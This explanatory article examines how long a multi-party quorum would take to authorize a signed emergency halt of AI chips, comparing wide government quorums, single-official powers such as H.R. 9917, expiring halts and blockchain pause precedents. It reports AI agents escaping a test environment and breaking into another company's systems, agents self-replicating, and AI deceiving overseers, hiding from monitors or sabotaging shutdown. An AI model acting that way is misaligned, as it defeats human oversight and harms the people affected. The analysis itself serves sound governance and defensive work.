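# How Long a Multi-Party Quorum Takes to Authorize an Emergency Halt of AI Chips

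## What must be signed, and where the time goes

Companies train and run the most capable AI systems on specialized processors, called AI chips, housed by the thousand in data centres. Some researchers and legislators want a way to stop these systems in an emergency. One option is a halt order, a signed command to the chips to stop or restrict computation. Some proposals would make the order valid only if enough separate people or governments (a quorum) sign it, so that no single official, thief or blackmailed employee could switch off a country's AI alone. Collecting the signatures takes time, because someone has to find the signers, convince them and get them to their keys during the emergency. Nobody has yet built a quorum for AI chips, so there is no direct measurement of how long this takes.

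### How a chip checks an order

A digital signature uses a pair of matched numbers, a private key and a public key. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the exact text of a message. Anyone with the public key can run a check that succeeds only if someone with the private key signed that text. If even one character of the message changes, the check fails.

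The chip itself checks the signature on a halt order. At the factory, the manufacturer stores the public key in mask ROM, a type of memory that cannot be rewritten. When a message arrives, a small circuit checks its signature against the stored key. If the signature is valid, the chip stops or slows down; otherwise it keeps running as before. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty such mechanisms, describes a published design for this circuit that needs about 40,000 transistors, on a class of chip that has 80 billion.

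A valid signature does not prove that a message is new, since somebody could record a genuine order and resend it a year later. The design Ansari describes deals with this with a nonce, a random number that the chip generates and the signer must include, so each signature works only once. An order for a million chips cannot easily include a million nonces, so it would more likely carry a serial number, and each chip would reject any order whose number was no higher than the last one it accepted.

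Without a signature check, an attacker could misuse the halt mechanism. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous machines, that anyone who can impersonate the authorized party can commandeer a system as easily as halt it. A wrongful halt is one that people sign by mistake, under deception, with stolen keys or in abuse of power. A signature check blocks forged orders, but not orders from a genuine keyholder who is wrong or has been fooled. The usual remedy for that is to require more keyholders to sign.

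### Quorums, thresholds and signing devices

A keyholder is a person or body that controls one of the keys, or one share of a key, needed to sign. Under an m-of-n quorum, any m of the n keyholders can produce a valid authorization, and m is the threshold. The blocking group is the smallest number of keyholders whose absence or refusal prevents authorization. It equals n − m + 1, which is three in a 5-of-7 quorum. If the threshold were raised to seven, a thief would need every key, but a single unreachable keyholder could hold up the order.

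The chip can receive the quorum's approval in two forms. In a multisignature, the five keyholders each attach a separate signature, and the chip checks each one against that keyholder's stored public key and counts the valid ones. In a threshold signature, the five use their shares of a key to jointly compute one ordinary-looking signature, which the chip checks once.

Careful keyholders would store their keys in a hardware security module (HSM) rather than on a laptop. An HSM is a tamper-resistant device that signs with a key without revealing it. Using one adds time because a keyholder who has agreed to sign still has to get to the device or connect to it securely.

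### From alarm to stopped chip

Suppose that at 03:00 UTC on a December night, a monitor at an AI developer flags an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) for starting copies of itself on rented servers in several countries. A 5-of-7 quorum can halt the chips. Its keyholders are in Tokyo (12:00), Beijing (11:00), Delhi (08:30), Washington (22:00), Brasília (midnight), Brussels (04:00) and London (03:00). The capitals and times are fictional, not a forecast.

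| Step | Part of time to signature? | The imagined incident (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection | No | 03:00: the monitor raises an alarm, and staff at the developer investigate |
| 2. Request for a halt | Starts the clock | 03:30: the developer's duty officer asks all seven keyholders to sign |
| 3. Reaching keyholders | Yes | Tokyo, Beijing, Delhi and Washington answer by 03:40; London wakes at 04:15 |
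| 4. Checking the request | Yes | Each keyholder calls the developer back on a separate line; London finishes at 04:35 |
| 5. Deliberating | Yes | The five confer until 05:15 |
| 6. Signing | Yes | Four sign within minutes; the London keyholder drives to a secure building and signs at 06:00 |
| 7. Combining signatures | Stops the clock | 06:00: software assembles the valid authorization in seconds |
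| 8. Delivery to the chips | No | After 06:00: the order travels over the network, and each chip checks it |

Time to signature, here two and a half hours, runs from the request to the complete valid signature. The steps before and after can easily take longer. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and Perez notes that OpenAI needed another four days to trace it to its own agents. According to Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI's responders must now pause suspicious activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule only helps if an alarm goes off, and Scribner adds that in a test Anthropic ran on AI monitors, half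 of 40 simulated attacks went unnoticed in all ten trials. If detection takes days, signing in two hours instead of six shortens the total response very little.

The request has to name what should stop, so somebody must already have chosen to halt the chips rather than intervene another way. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the options into intervention levels, from hardware and physical infrastructure up to software and communications. Each level has one or more intervention owners, who have the technical control to carry out a shutdown and may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. Each level also allows narrow and broad actions. On the network, an intervention owner might block one address or many, and at the infrastructure level, one might disconnect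 a single chip or a whole data centre.

The right level of intervention depends on the incident. Blocking addresses or restricting access may be enough against a criminal who misuses a commercial model. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may call for several broad actions at once and more coordination. Feldgoise and colleagues propose that officials work out where the incident originates, the least disruptive intervention that would end it, who owns that intervention and how to contact them, and how to verify that it worked. Unless somebody has done this work before 03:30, the keyholders have to do it, which lengthens the checking and the deliberation.

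A chip halt becomes attractive once milder measures have failed. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), describes escalating responses that start with monitoring and end with cutting the electricity. It calls that last step a weak backstop, partly because on-site backup power kept data centres running when their grid connection failed in two recent events. Chips that stop on a signed order would stop regardless of their power source.

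At 03:30 in the imagined incident, four keyholders are awake and three are probably asleep. Three missing keyholders are enough to block the order, so it can't proceed until one of them answers the phone. The four who are awake can start their checks while the London keyholder's phone rings, so the steps overlap and their durations don't simply add up. The total time depends on how quickly the fifth-fastest keyholder signs.

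Keyholders can't easily skip checking the evidence, even in an emergency. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable AI system could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order a shutdown, or hide the problem by feeding its operators false monitoring data. The same methods could cause an unnecessary halt. A keyholder in Tokyo who sees only what the developer sends has little protection against either error, and a call on a separate line confirms who is asking but not that the evidence is sound.

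Deliberation is probably the hardest step to bound. Colgan and colleagues note that a response can fail because people don't agree quickly enough that control has been lost. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, told Hall for the *Scientific American* article *What even is an AI kill switch?* that people may have to decide before they have all the information. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that the incentives work against using a kill switch, because a shutdown hurts competitiveness and disrupts operations. A government whose own companies would lose the use of their chips for a day has the same reason to ask for another hour to gather evidence. Keyholders could shorten the argument by agreeing on criteria in advance, but only for incidents that resemble the ones they had in mind.

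The cryptography is quick by comparison, since devices compute and combine signatures in seconds. The London keyholder spends the 45 minutes needed for step 6 travelling by car. Delivery adds some uncertainty, because a halt order sent over a network cannot reach a chip that its operator has taken offline. A halt also does not undo what an agent has already done. Perez lists sent messages, placed orders and altered records among the effects that remain after any stop.

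### An order that stops chips and a permission that lapses

In the incident above, chips run until somebody tells them to stop. Under a licensing scheme, a chip instead needs a signed permission to keep running, and that permission expires. Nitzberg described a strict version to Hall, in which each data-centre chip must receive a message every minute or stop. Ansari reports a RAND scheme under which a chip whose licence has expired falls back to 1% of its performance instead of stopping.

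The two designs have opposite defaults when too few keyholders respond. If three of the seven sleep through a request for a halt, the chips keep running, but if they sleep through a licence renewal, the chips stop. With licences, the wait in an emergency depends on how much time is left on the current licence, not on how long it takes to collect signatures. In the imagined incident, a licence that runs until midnight would leave the chips working for another twenty and a half hours after the request at 03:30. Perez sees the reversed default as a partial answer to the problem of firms that judge for themselves whether they must stop, but adds that everything then depends on who decides about renewal and on what evidence.

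### What exists in December 2026

As far as public documents show, no AI chip on sale in December 2026 accepts a multi-party halt order. Some of the necessary parts exist. According to Ansari, NVIDIA's widely used H100 chip has cryptographic keys fused into it at manufacture and checks the signature on its basic software when it starts up, but no one has connected these features to an outside quorum. Ansari rates hardware off-switches as still requiring research and development. Multi-party control of training runs has no prototype, and Ansari rates it as speculative, the lowest grade on a four-point scale. Ansari also considers it an open question what should happen when a signatory does not respond.

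Other assessments agree, although not all are independent of each other. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gave restrictions built into the hardware a low readiness grade, meaning that they lack even functional prototypes. It gave a high grade to data centre controls, which include kill switches for chips. People inside a facility can therefore stop its chips today, but a chip that checks a remote order for itself is still missing. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) repeats the finding of earlier surveys that hardware enforcement still consists largely of policy proposals. FlexHEG, a guard processor that would sit beside the chip, and off-switches embedded throughout the chip are both still only designs.

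Treaty drafters have nonetheless begun to rely on such devices. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Four include kill switches, three include licences enforced through the chip's firmware, and only one includes both.

In September 2026 NVIDIA (2026) presented the closest new product, a safety platform for AI agents in which a separate processor sits on a server's only path to the AI model. Its watchdog software, Sentry, contains individual agents rather than halting chips, and can do so within milliseconds, according to a technical description NVIDIA (2026) published in October. Sentry is that fast because it applies rules people wrote beforehand to each agent's traffic, without waiting for anyone's approval.

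NVIDIA has also argued publicly against remote off-switches. At the end of July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned the company over fears that its H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely. NVIDIA replied that its chips contain no backdoor that would give anyone remote access or control (Fortune, 2025), and in a blog post it called kill switches single points of failure. A quorum partly addresses that objection, since one stolen key would not be enough to halt the chips, but a flaw in the checking circuit would still affect every chip that shares the design.

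American legislation on the chips themselves has so far focused on their location. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, and in November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Checking a chip's location does not halt it, and Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that the bipartisan location bill then before Congress would not mandate kill switches.

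### Who would decide

Arguments about AI kill switches in 2026 were largely about authority. On 12 June the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez stresses that this was an export measure with the effect of a stop, because Congress has never enacted a power to halt a running AI system. In July two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the Secretary of Homeland Security that power. By mid-September, Hall reports, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had floated mandatory kill switches, while the bill was still in committee.

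Laws elsewhere do not settle the matter either. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in seven. None of those in force covers the chips. The EU's AI Act divides the power to halt among four actors, three of them private, and mostly regulates the order in which they notify one another. In Korea, the head of any central administrative agency may request an emergency shutdown, which leaves open who should act first. Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals focus on who should decide and neglect how the decision would be carried out. A signing quorum involves both problems, because the rule that says who decides also determines how many people must be contacted.

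Proposals for authorizing an emergency halt take three forms: many governments sign together, one official or a small group acts alone, or nobody signs during the emergency because the chips stop when their licences expire. They differ on how long people take to respond, how the size of the threshold and the spread of keyholders across time zones affect that wait, where the signing devices are kept, and what happens when too few keyholders respond.

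## The case for requiring many governments to sign

A government that could remotely stop another country's AI chips might use that power as a weapon in a trade dispute or at the start of a war. The target would lose computing power that its companies and armed forces rely on. Supporters of a wide quorum argue that governments will allow such a mechanism into their data centres only if no single state can trigger it.

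Access to chips is already a tool of foreign policy. In November 2026 the US government issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that China's commerce ministry had vowed to retaliate if Washington enforced them. A halt order could go further than restricting remote access and stop chips that a foreign company has already bought and installed.

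Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political rather than technical, because a remote off switch creates a single point of leverage that many states will find unacceptable. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for international control of a dangerous technology, is not a precedent because it works with the consent of its member states and cannot switch off a reactor remotely.

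A national switch also can't stop copies of an agent running on servers in other countries. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported that the British government had rejected calls for an AI kill switch. The headline quoted a warning that superintelligences created in the US would steamroll Britain anyway.

### What the FlexHEG papers propose

The most developed plan for sharing control over chips comes from a series of papers on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a guarantee processor that handles all data and instructions going to or from an AI chip, so it can block whatever its rules forbid. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both. If somebody tries to open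 it, the device wipes its secret keys, and it could also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip.

The guarantee processor enforces a ruleset that its controllers can update. Petrie and colleagues leave open who the controllers are, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. An earlier interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), would require k of n authorized parties to sign every firmware update, where k is the threshold this reference calls m. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) adds that different kinds of update could need different approvers. A halt order would fit this scheme as an update that forbids most or all computation.

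*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a version for governments. A small set of approvers, each a major state or group of states, would have their public keys put into the guarantee processor at assembly. Every approver must sign a new ruleset before it takes effect. Each ruleset expires after a period such as three months, and if the approvers can't agree on a successor, a smaller fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one. This arrangement suits long-term rules better than emergencies, because a halt would change the rules and so need every approver's signature.

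Aarne and Petrie also ask why a powerful state would bind itself in this way. They model two rival blocs that each value staying in the agreement at 1, winning an uncontrolled AI race at W, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If the race ends in catastrophe with probability d, and the bloc that defects first otherwise wins with probability p, then defecting has an expected value of W × (1 − d) × p. Staying is better as long as that product is below 1. With W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, defecting is better only if p is above about 74%. With W = 2 and the same d, the threshold falls to about 56%, so even a modest head start would be tempting. The conclusion depends heavily on how much governments want to win, which nobody can measure well.

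The signatures protect a state only if it trusts the device that checks them, because a hidden flaw could let the designer stop chips without any signature. Aarne and Petrie suggest either open designs that experts from several countries review, or two guarantee processors, one from each rival bloc, with the device locking down if their outputs disagree. But under the second option, a bloc that hid a trigger in its own processor could force a disagreement, and the lockdown would have the same effect as a halt.

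### Forging a halt and blocking one

Under an m-of-n rule, anyone who wants to forge a halt has to steal or coerce m keys, or persuade their holders to sign. Blocking a halt requires stopping n − m + 1 keyholders from signing, because if only n − m are missing, the remaining m can still authorize it. Aarne and Petrie put the number of votes needed to block at n − k, where k is the threshold. This is one too few, because if three of twelve keyholders are missing, the other nine can still meet a threshold of nine.

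If a halt needs signatures from m of n keyholders, forging one takes m keys and blocking one takes n − m + 1 keyholders. These numbers add up to n + 1, so with a fixed group, raising the threshold by one makes a halt one key harder to forge and one keyholder easier to block. Only a larger group can make a halt harder both to forge and to block, and that means more people to call and convince.

| Rule | Keys needed to forge a halt | Keyholders needed to block a halt |
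|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 5 |
| 7-of-12 | 7 | 6 |
| 9-of-12 | 9 | 4 |
| 12-of-12 | 12 | 1 |

Under a 3-of-5 quorum, an attacker must control three of the five keyholders either to force a halt or to block one. Five governments can be contacted quickly, but an alliance of three could halt everyone else's chips without breaking any rule. A 5-of-9 quorum raises both thresholds to five. The remaining governments can still authorize a halt if four are unavailable or opposed, and an alliance needs five members to act alone.

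In a group of twelve governments, the number of signatures needed to authorize a halt and the number of absences needed to block it add up to thirteen, so the two can't be equal. Under a 7-of-12 rule, seven governments can overrule the other five, and six absences can stop the order. A 9-of-12 rule makes abuse harder, since nine governments would have to take part, but four absences are enough to block a halt. A regional telephone failure could make four keyholders unreachable, although how often that many are out of reach at once depends on time zones and how quickly people answer. Under a 12-of-12 rule, a thief needs every key, but one unreachable official can hold up the halt.

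These counts assume the keys are independent, but often they won't be. Aarne and Petrie consider voting systems in which some states hold several votes, and they expect a state to make its representatives vote together. A state with four of twelve votes could then block a 9-of-12 order on its own. Close allies might also vote together, so the choice of keyholders matters as much as the threshold.

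Requiring many signatures protects against wrongful halts only if the governments are signing halt orders. The effect reverses if they sign licences that a chip needs to keep running. If a licence from any one of five governments is enough, all five must refuse before the chip stops, which is as demanding as a 5-of-5 halt order. Aarne and Petrie suggest this arrangement as a protection against abuse. If all five must sign the licence, any one of them can stop the chip by refusing. Aarne and Petrie also discuss this arrangement, as a mutual veto that would let states lagging in AI press the leaders to slow down or share technology.

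### A flat threshold or a veto for every bloc

Under a flat threshold, any m signatures are enough to authorize a halt. If the twelve keyholders belong to three rival blocs of four, a 7-of-12 threshold lets two blocs, with eight keys between them, halt the third bloc's chips over its protests. With 9-of-12, they would need at least one signature from the third bloc.

A bloc rule makes that protection explicit. The chip might accept an order only if at least two keyholders from each bloc have signed it. Six signatures would then be enough, fewer than under either flat threshold, but a thief would need keys from all three blocs. However, three absentees from the same bloc can block the halt, no matter how many keyholders in the other two blocs sign. Those three may well share a time zone, and they may also answer to a single government that has told them to refuse.

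Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, whatever the formal voting system. Without one, other states could combine against them while following the procedure. They might pass a rule that throttles a type of chip used mainly in one country, or threaten to do so until that country shares its technology. Aarne and Petrie see no clear way to guarantee that rules will be neutral. David Dalrymple's original FlexHEG concept limited what future rules could contain, so that even a full quorum could not give itself new powers. Petrie and colleagues now think this is probably infeasible, at least in early versions. Without such limits, a state's main protection is its power to refuse to sign.

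Smaller states would benefit less from such a system. Aarne and Petrie propose that they act together as one collective approver, which gives them a stake without adding dozens of separate vetoes. The collective would need its own procedure for deciding when to sign, and in an emergency the time that procedure takes would count toward the time to signature.

A veto can also be abused. Aarne and Petrie describe how a state could secretly find a way around the restrictions on its chips and then refuse to sign the update that would close the gap, leaving it the only state free of the rules. An emergency halt has a similar problem, because the government with the strongest reason to refuse may be the one whose company or military lost control of the system. Under the bloc rule, its allies could keep everyone's chips running.

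Some states might accept a supermajority rule without a veto. Aarne and Petrie note that a supermajority could restrain a state that was gathering too much power, and that governments might agree to one if they didn't know whether they would someday be its target. A baseline ruleset would make that risk easier to bear by permanently allowing chips a minimum of computation, for instance on small clusters. But a dangerous system small enough to fit within the baseline would keep running during an emergency halt. Even with a baseline, Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept indefinitely losing the ability to do frontier AI research, and they think the baseline would be very hard to build into early devices.

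### Whether such a body could act in time

The main objection is that a body designed to prevent abuse may be unable to act. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that more approvers take longer to agree. They also point out that when everyone must consent, the group can act only once its most risk-tolerant member agrees, and a larger group is likely to have a more risk-tolerant member. In the incident imagined earlier, five of seven keyholders completed the order at 06:00. If all seven had needed to sign, the order would still have lacked approval from Brussels and Brasília then.

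Aarne and Petrie wrote mainly about rules that last for months, where a week's delay is tolerable. They also considered whether a state that broke the rules could do catastrophic damage or gain a decisive advantage within hours, and in April 2025 they found this implausible given AI capabilities at the time. AI systems have become far more capable since, and the argument for letting a small group act rests on the view that a delay of hours now matters.

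Governments may also hesitate to sign if they can't tell whether others will comply. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assessed how well states could check one another's compliance with different kinds of AI agreement. They judged that agreements on detecting and responding to computational emergencies can't be verified with present means, and only "maybe" could be after five years of serious effort. They deliberately chose pessimistic assumptions, so the real prospects may be better. Still, a government's fear of stopping its own chips while a rival's keep running could delay its signature even when the evidence of danger is good.

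There is also little agreement on when a halt would be justified. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that even the lawmakers' plans for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would trigger one, what it would shut off and when. Twelve governments would have to settle the same questions across different legal systems, preferably before the first emergency.

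Supporters of a wide quorum can reply that an order signed faster by fewer governments may not work. Petrie and colleagues point out that the owner of a chip controls what information reaches it and can therefore block a stop signal. A government that regards a foreign halt order as an attack could tell its data centres to filter out the message. The order might be signed within ten minutes and still stop no chips in that country. A government that has signed the order has a reason to make sure the message gets through.

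The reply also applies to the years before any emergency, because states must first agree to put the mechanism into their chips. Petrie and colleagues think a comprehensive agreement is very unlikely unless major states become convinced that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology. They add that states might see even a jointly controlled ruleset as a violation of their sovereignty. A state that can manufacture advanced chips could also leave the agreement gradually by producing unrestricted ones. If one country controlled the halt mechanism, others would have a strong reason to do that, or to refuse the chips in the first place.

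This reply makes a convincing case that governments must consent, but not that every government must consent again to each halt. States could agree by treaty that any nine of twelve may stop all chips for a day, and accept that they will sometimes be outvoted. An outvoted state could still block the signal, so it is uncertain whether states would keep their word. The reply is weaker still for chips on a government's own territory. A state that finds an escaped agent on domestic servers needs no foreign signature to cut power to them, and few governments would join a treaty that made them wait for one.

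## The case for letting one official or a small group act

A government can act against servers at home without a foreign signature. Supporters of a low threshold want a halt order to work the same way, with one official or a few keyholders able to stop chips immediately.

Their first argument is that an AI agent can do a lot of damage while people confer. The model that escaped OpenAI's test in July 2026 took tens of thousands of actions, according to *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece by California congressman Ted Lieu. In the imagined incident, the 5-of-7 quorum needed two and a half hours to sign. An agent could use that time to copy itself to machines that no halt order reaches, so even a properly authorized order would come too late.

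The second argument is that a short halt can be undone. The chips restart, and a training run can usually resume from its last saved state. Suppose a 12-hour halt does 1 unit of harm whether or not the alarm is genuine, and waiting for more signatures does 20 units of harm if it is. Halting at once is then the better choice whenever the chance of a genuine alarm is above 5%. This example uses invented numbers and assumes the halt prevents all the damage. A halt could also stop chips that hospitals or payment systems depend on, and those lost hours can't be made up.

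Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said that AI systems do not yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and that he would rather require monitoring (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). If Gates is right, a slower quorum would be enough for now. But chips stay in service for years, so their designers have to plan for the systems that will run on them later.

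### One department's order in June 2026

The US government has already come close to a single-signer halt. The Commerce Department's directive of 12 June, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models, reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the models were off by the next evening. The order took effect this quickly because Anthropic complied and could cut off access on its own systems.

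The evidence behind the order was thin, at least by Anthropic's account. The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, and the government had given only a verbal description of a possible way around one model's safeguards. Anthropic examined a report it believed was the basis for the order and concluded that other public models could do the same things. It had an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion. Even so, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

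Ending the halt took much longer than starting it. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had relaxed the controls after more than two weeks of talks, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The week before, the government had let more than 100 American companies and agencies use one of the models. According to public accounts, the restrictions ended through negotiation, with no sign that they had an expiry date.

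### What H.R. 9917 would allow

Rep. Ted Lieu's office complained in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" used an export law to shut down Anthropic's models. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want to replace such improvisation with a specific legal power.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a U.S. House bill, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down an AI system. The Secretary would act through the director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The power would cover a system only if its training used more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

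Before giving an order, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

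Loss of control could cover much ordinary misbehaviour by AI agents, and it requires no damage. This lets the Secretary act early, but it also gives a hostile Secretary wide discretion.

The Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Giella described the bill as authorizing all three officials to step in, but its text gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security alone. The order would be valid even if either of the other two objected. In quorum terms, this is a 1-of-1 rule with two advisers. The bill sets no minimum length or form for their advice, so a short phone call might be enough. The blocking group is also one, because nobody else can give the order if the Secretary of Homeland Security refuses.

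The bill's deadlines mostly apply to what happens before and after the decision.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Report a covered incident | The company | 15 days after learning of it |
| Consult, decide and issue an order | The Secretary | No limit |
| Save the model and its records, notify users, confirm the shutdown | The company | "As soon as practicable" |
| Ask for reconsideration | The company | 48 hours after the order |
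| Rule on that request | The Secretary | Five days; silence counts as refusal |
| Ask a federal appeals court for review | The company | 60 days after the order |

A request for reconsideration does not suspend the order, so the system stays off during the review. The order also has no expiry date. The first row is the weakest point in an emergency, because a company could wait two weeks before telling the one official who can act within minutes.

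Penalties reach $2 million a day for breaking the bill's general requirements and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, after notice and a chance for a hearing. The smallest company the bill covers earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so each day of defying an order would cost it roughly two weeks' revenue. A company earning $50 billion a year from its system would lose about a seventh of its daily revenue and might find it cheaper to pay than to shut down.

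By the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before new members arrived in January. Its prospects are uncertain. In September the Senate blocked a related bill from Republican John Kennedy that would have required developers to build in a shutdown capability. Giella also recalled that President Trump had threatened to veto Democratic legislation.

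The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, although Lieu's office presented it as a response to that incident. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the breach began inside a structured test, which the bill's definition of a covered incident excludes, and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could argue that an agent loose on another company's servers is no longer in a test. It would be harder to argue that an unreleased model meets the requirement that the company offer the system to others.

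### A halt that expires unless more keyholders extend it

H.R. 9917 limits who may impose a halt but not how long it lasts. The strongest case for a small group relies on a time limit. A few keyholders can impose a halt, but it ends automatically after a set number of hours unless a larger quorum extends it. Because the halt is temporary, they need not first prove to a dozen governments that the danger is real.

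Each chip could store public keys for two groups. Any two of five emergency keyholders could stop the chip for up to 12 hours, and any seven of twelve governments could extend the halt. In the imagined incident, the developer asks for a halt at 03:30 UTC. The emergency keyholders are in Tokyo, Delhi, Washington, Brussels and London. The keyholders in Tokyo and Delhi answer by 03:40, call the developer back on a separate line, and sign at 04:00, two hours before the 5-of-7 quorum authorized the halt.

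The halt now lasts until 16:00. The other governments can study the logs while the chips are stopped, and anyone who sleeps eight hours will be awake for at least four of the twelve. If seven governments sign by 15:30, half an hour remains to deliver the extension, but the chips restart at 16:00 if only six sign. The chip has to time the twelve hours itself, because an operator who could set its clock forward could end the halt early.

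| What an attacker wants | 7-of-12 quorum alone | 2-of-5 halt, 7-of-12 extension |
|---|---|---|
| A wrongful halt of up to 12 hours | 7 keys | 2 keys |
| A wrongful halt that lasts longer | 7 keys | 7 keys |
| No quick halt in a real emergency | 6 keyholders absent or refusing | 4 of the 5 absent or refusing |
| A genuine halt that ends after 12 hours | Not possible without an expiry | 6 of the 12 absent or refusing |

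The short halt is faster to authorize but much easier to forge. The longer halt is as hard to forge as before, provided that the emergency keyholders cannot sign a second short halt when the first ends.

Twelve hours is only an example. Lido, a service that pools cryptocurrency deposits on the Ethereum blockchain, has a rule for choosing how long an emergency pause lasts. Its token holders govern it by voting, which can take several days, so a committee can act before a vote by using what Lido's *GateSeal* documentation calls a panic button. According to Lido's *Emergency Brakes* page, any three of six signers can pause withdrawals for 11 days, and the pause ends automatically unless the token holders vote to extend it. Lido set the length at twice the time its governance needs to react, plus one day, which implies a reaction time of five days. The extra time allows for a second vote if too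 few people vote in the first.

The same reasoning would justify a twelve-hour halt for chips, with two hours to spare, if seven governments could decide in five hours. If they need a day, the short halt should last at least two days, and a wrongful one would do far more harm. So even if the first signature comes quickly, the large quorum still needs to be reasonably fast.

Lido also raises the threshold as a pause gets longer. *LIP-28*, a Lido governance proposal, describes a second committee that can extend an existing pause indefinitely, until token holders vote to lift it. The committee has the same six signers but needs five to approve, because its decision lasts longer and is less urgent. It can act only when the governance system has left its normal state, for instance during a formal dispute. A chip scheme with twelve governments in the second stage would be safer in one respect,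 since keys stolen from the first group would not help a thief extend the halt.

### Liqwid's single-signer switch

Liqwid, a lending service on the Cardano blockchain, went further and proposed a halt switch that one person could use. On 10 January 2024, the price feed that Liqwid's loans depend on reported that a digital coin meant to be worth one dollar had fallen to a tenth of a cent and then risen to eight dollars. Liqwid concluded that in a similar incident its team would have to decide on a halt within 5 to 15 minutes.

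Liqwid proposed a switch that would let any one member of its core team stop all its markets. The system would record the person's name and the time, and alert the team whenever somebody stopped or restarted the markets. The switch would work alongside the older Pause Guardian, which can also halt the service but needs four signers. Liqwid also proposed automatic price limits so that people would not have to react to every bad reading.

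*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026), a study of emergency powers on blockchains, describes the pairing of a lone signer with a guardian as defence in depth. The lone signer is fast, and the guardian adds oversight but takes longer to coordinate. In the study's incident data, small groups of signers generally contained attacks faster than larger bodies did. The study classes Liqwid's market pause in October 2025 as the act of a delegated body, so the single-signer switch was apparently not used that time.

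Liqwid's design is evidence that an organization will trust one person with a halt when minutes matter. But the team was halting its own service, and it knew everyone who held that power and could remove them. The operator of a Chinese data centre has no such relationship with a keyholder in Washington. Liqwid also left restarting to its staff, whereas a chip halt that expires would end without anyone's cooperation.

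### Stolen keys, false alarms and threats

With a 2-of-5 rule, a thief needs only two keys to stop every chip that accepts the order. Elem and Talmon describe how an attacker used compromised hardware wallets to take about $50 million from Radiant Capital, another lending service, in October 2024. Radiant then removed the compromised signers from its quorum. Two keys stored in the same kind of device may be compromised together, in which case the count in the table overstates the protection.

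The expiry limits what a thief can gain from stolen keys, because a halt ordered with them ends after twelve hours. The larger group could be allowed to end it sooner. If early release takes seven signatures, six governments could block it by refusing to sign, but the wrongful halt would still end at the expiry. A lower threshold for release would be a mistake, because an attacker could then cancel a genuine halt with a few stolen keys.

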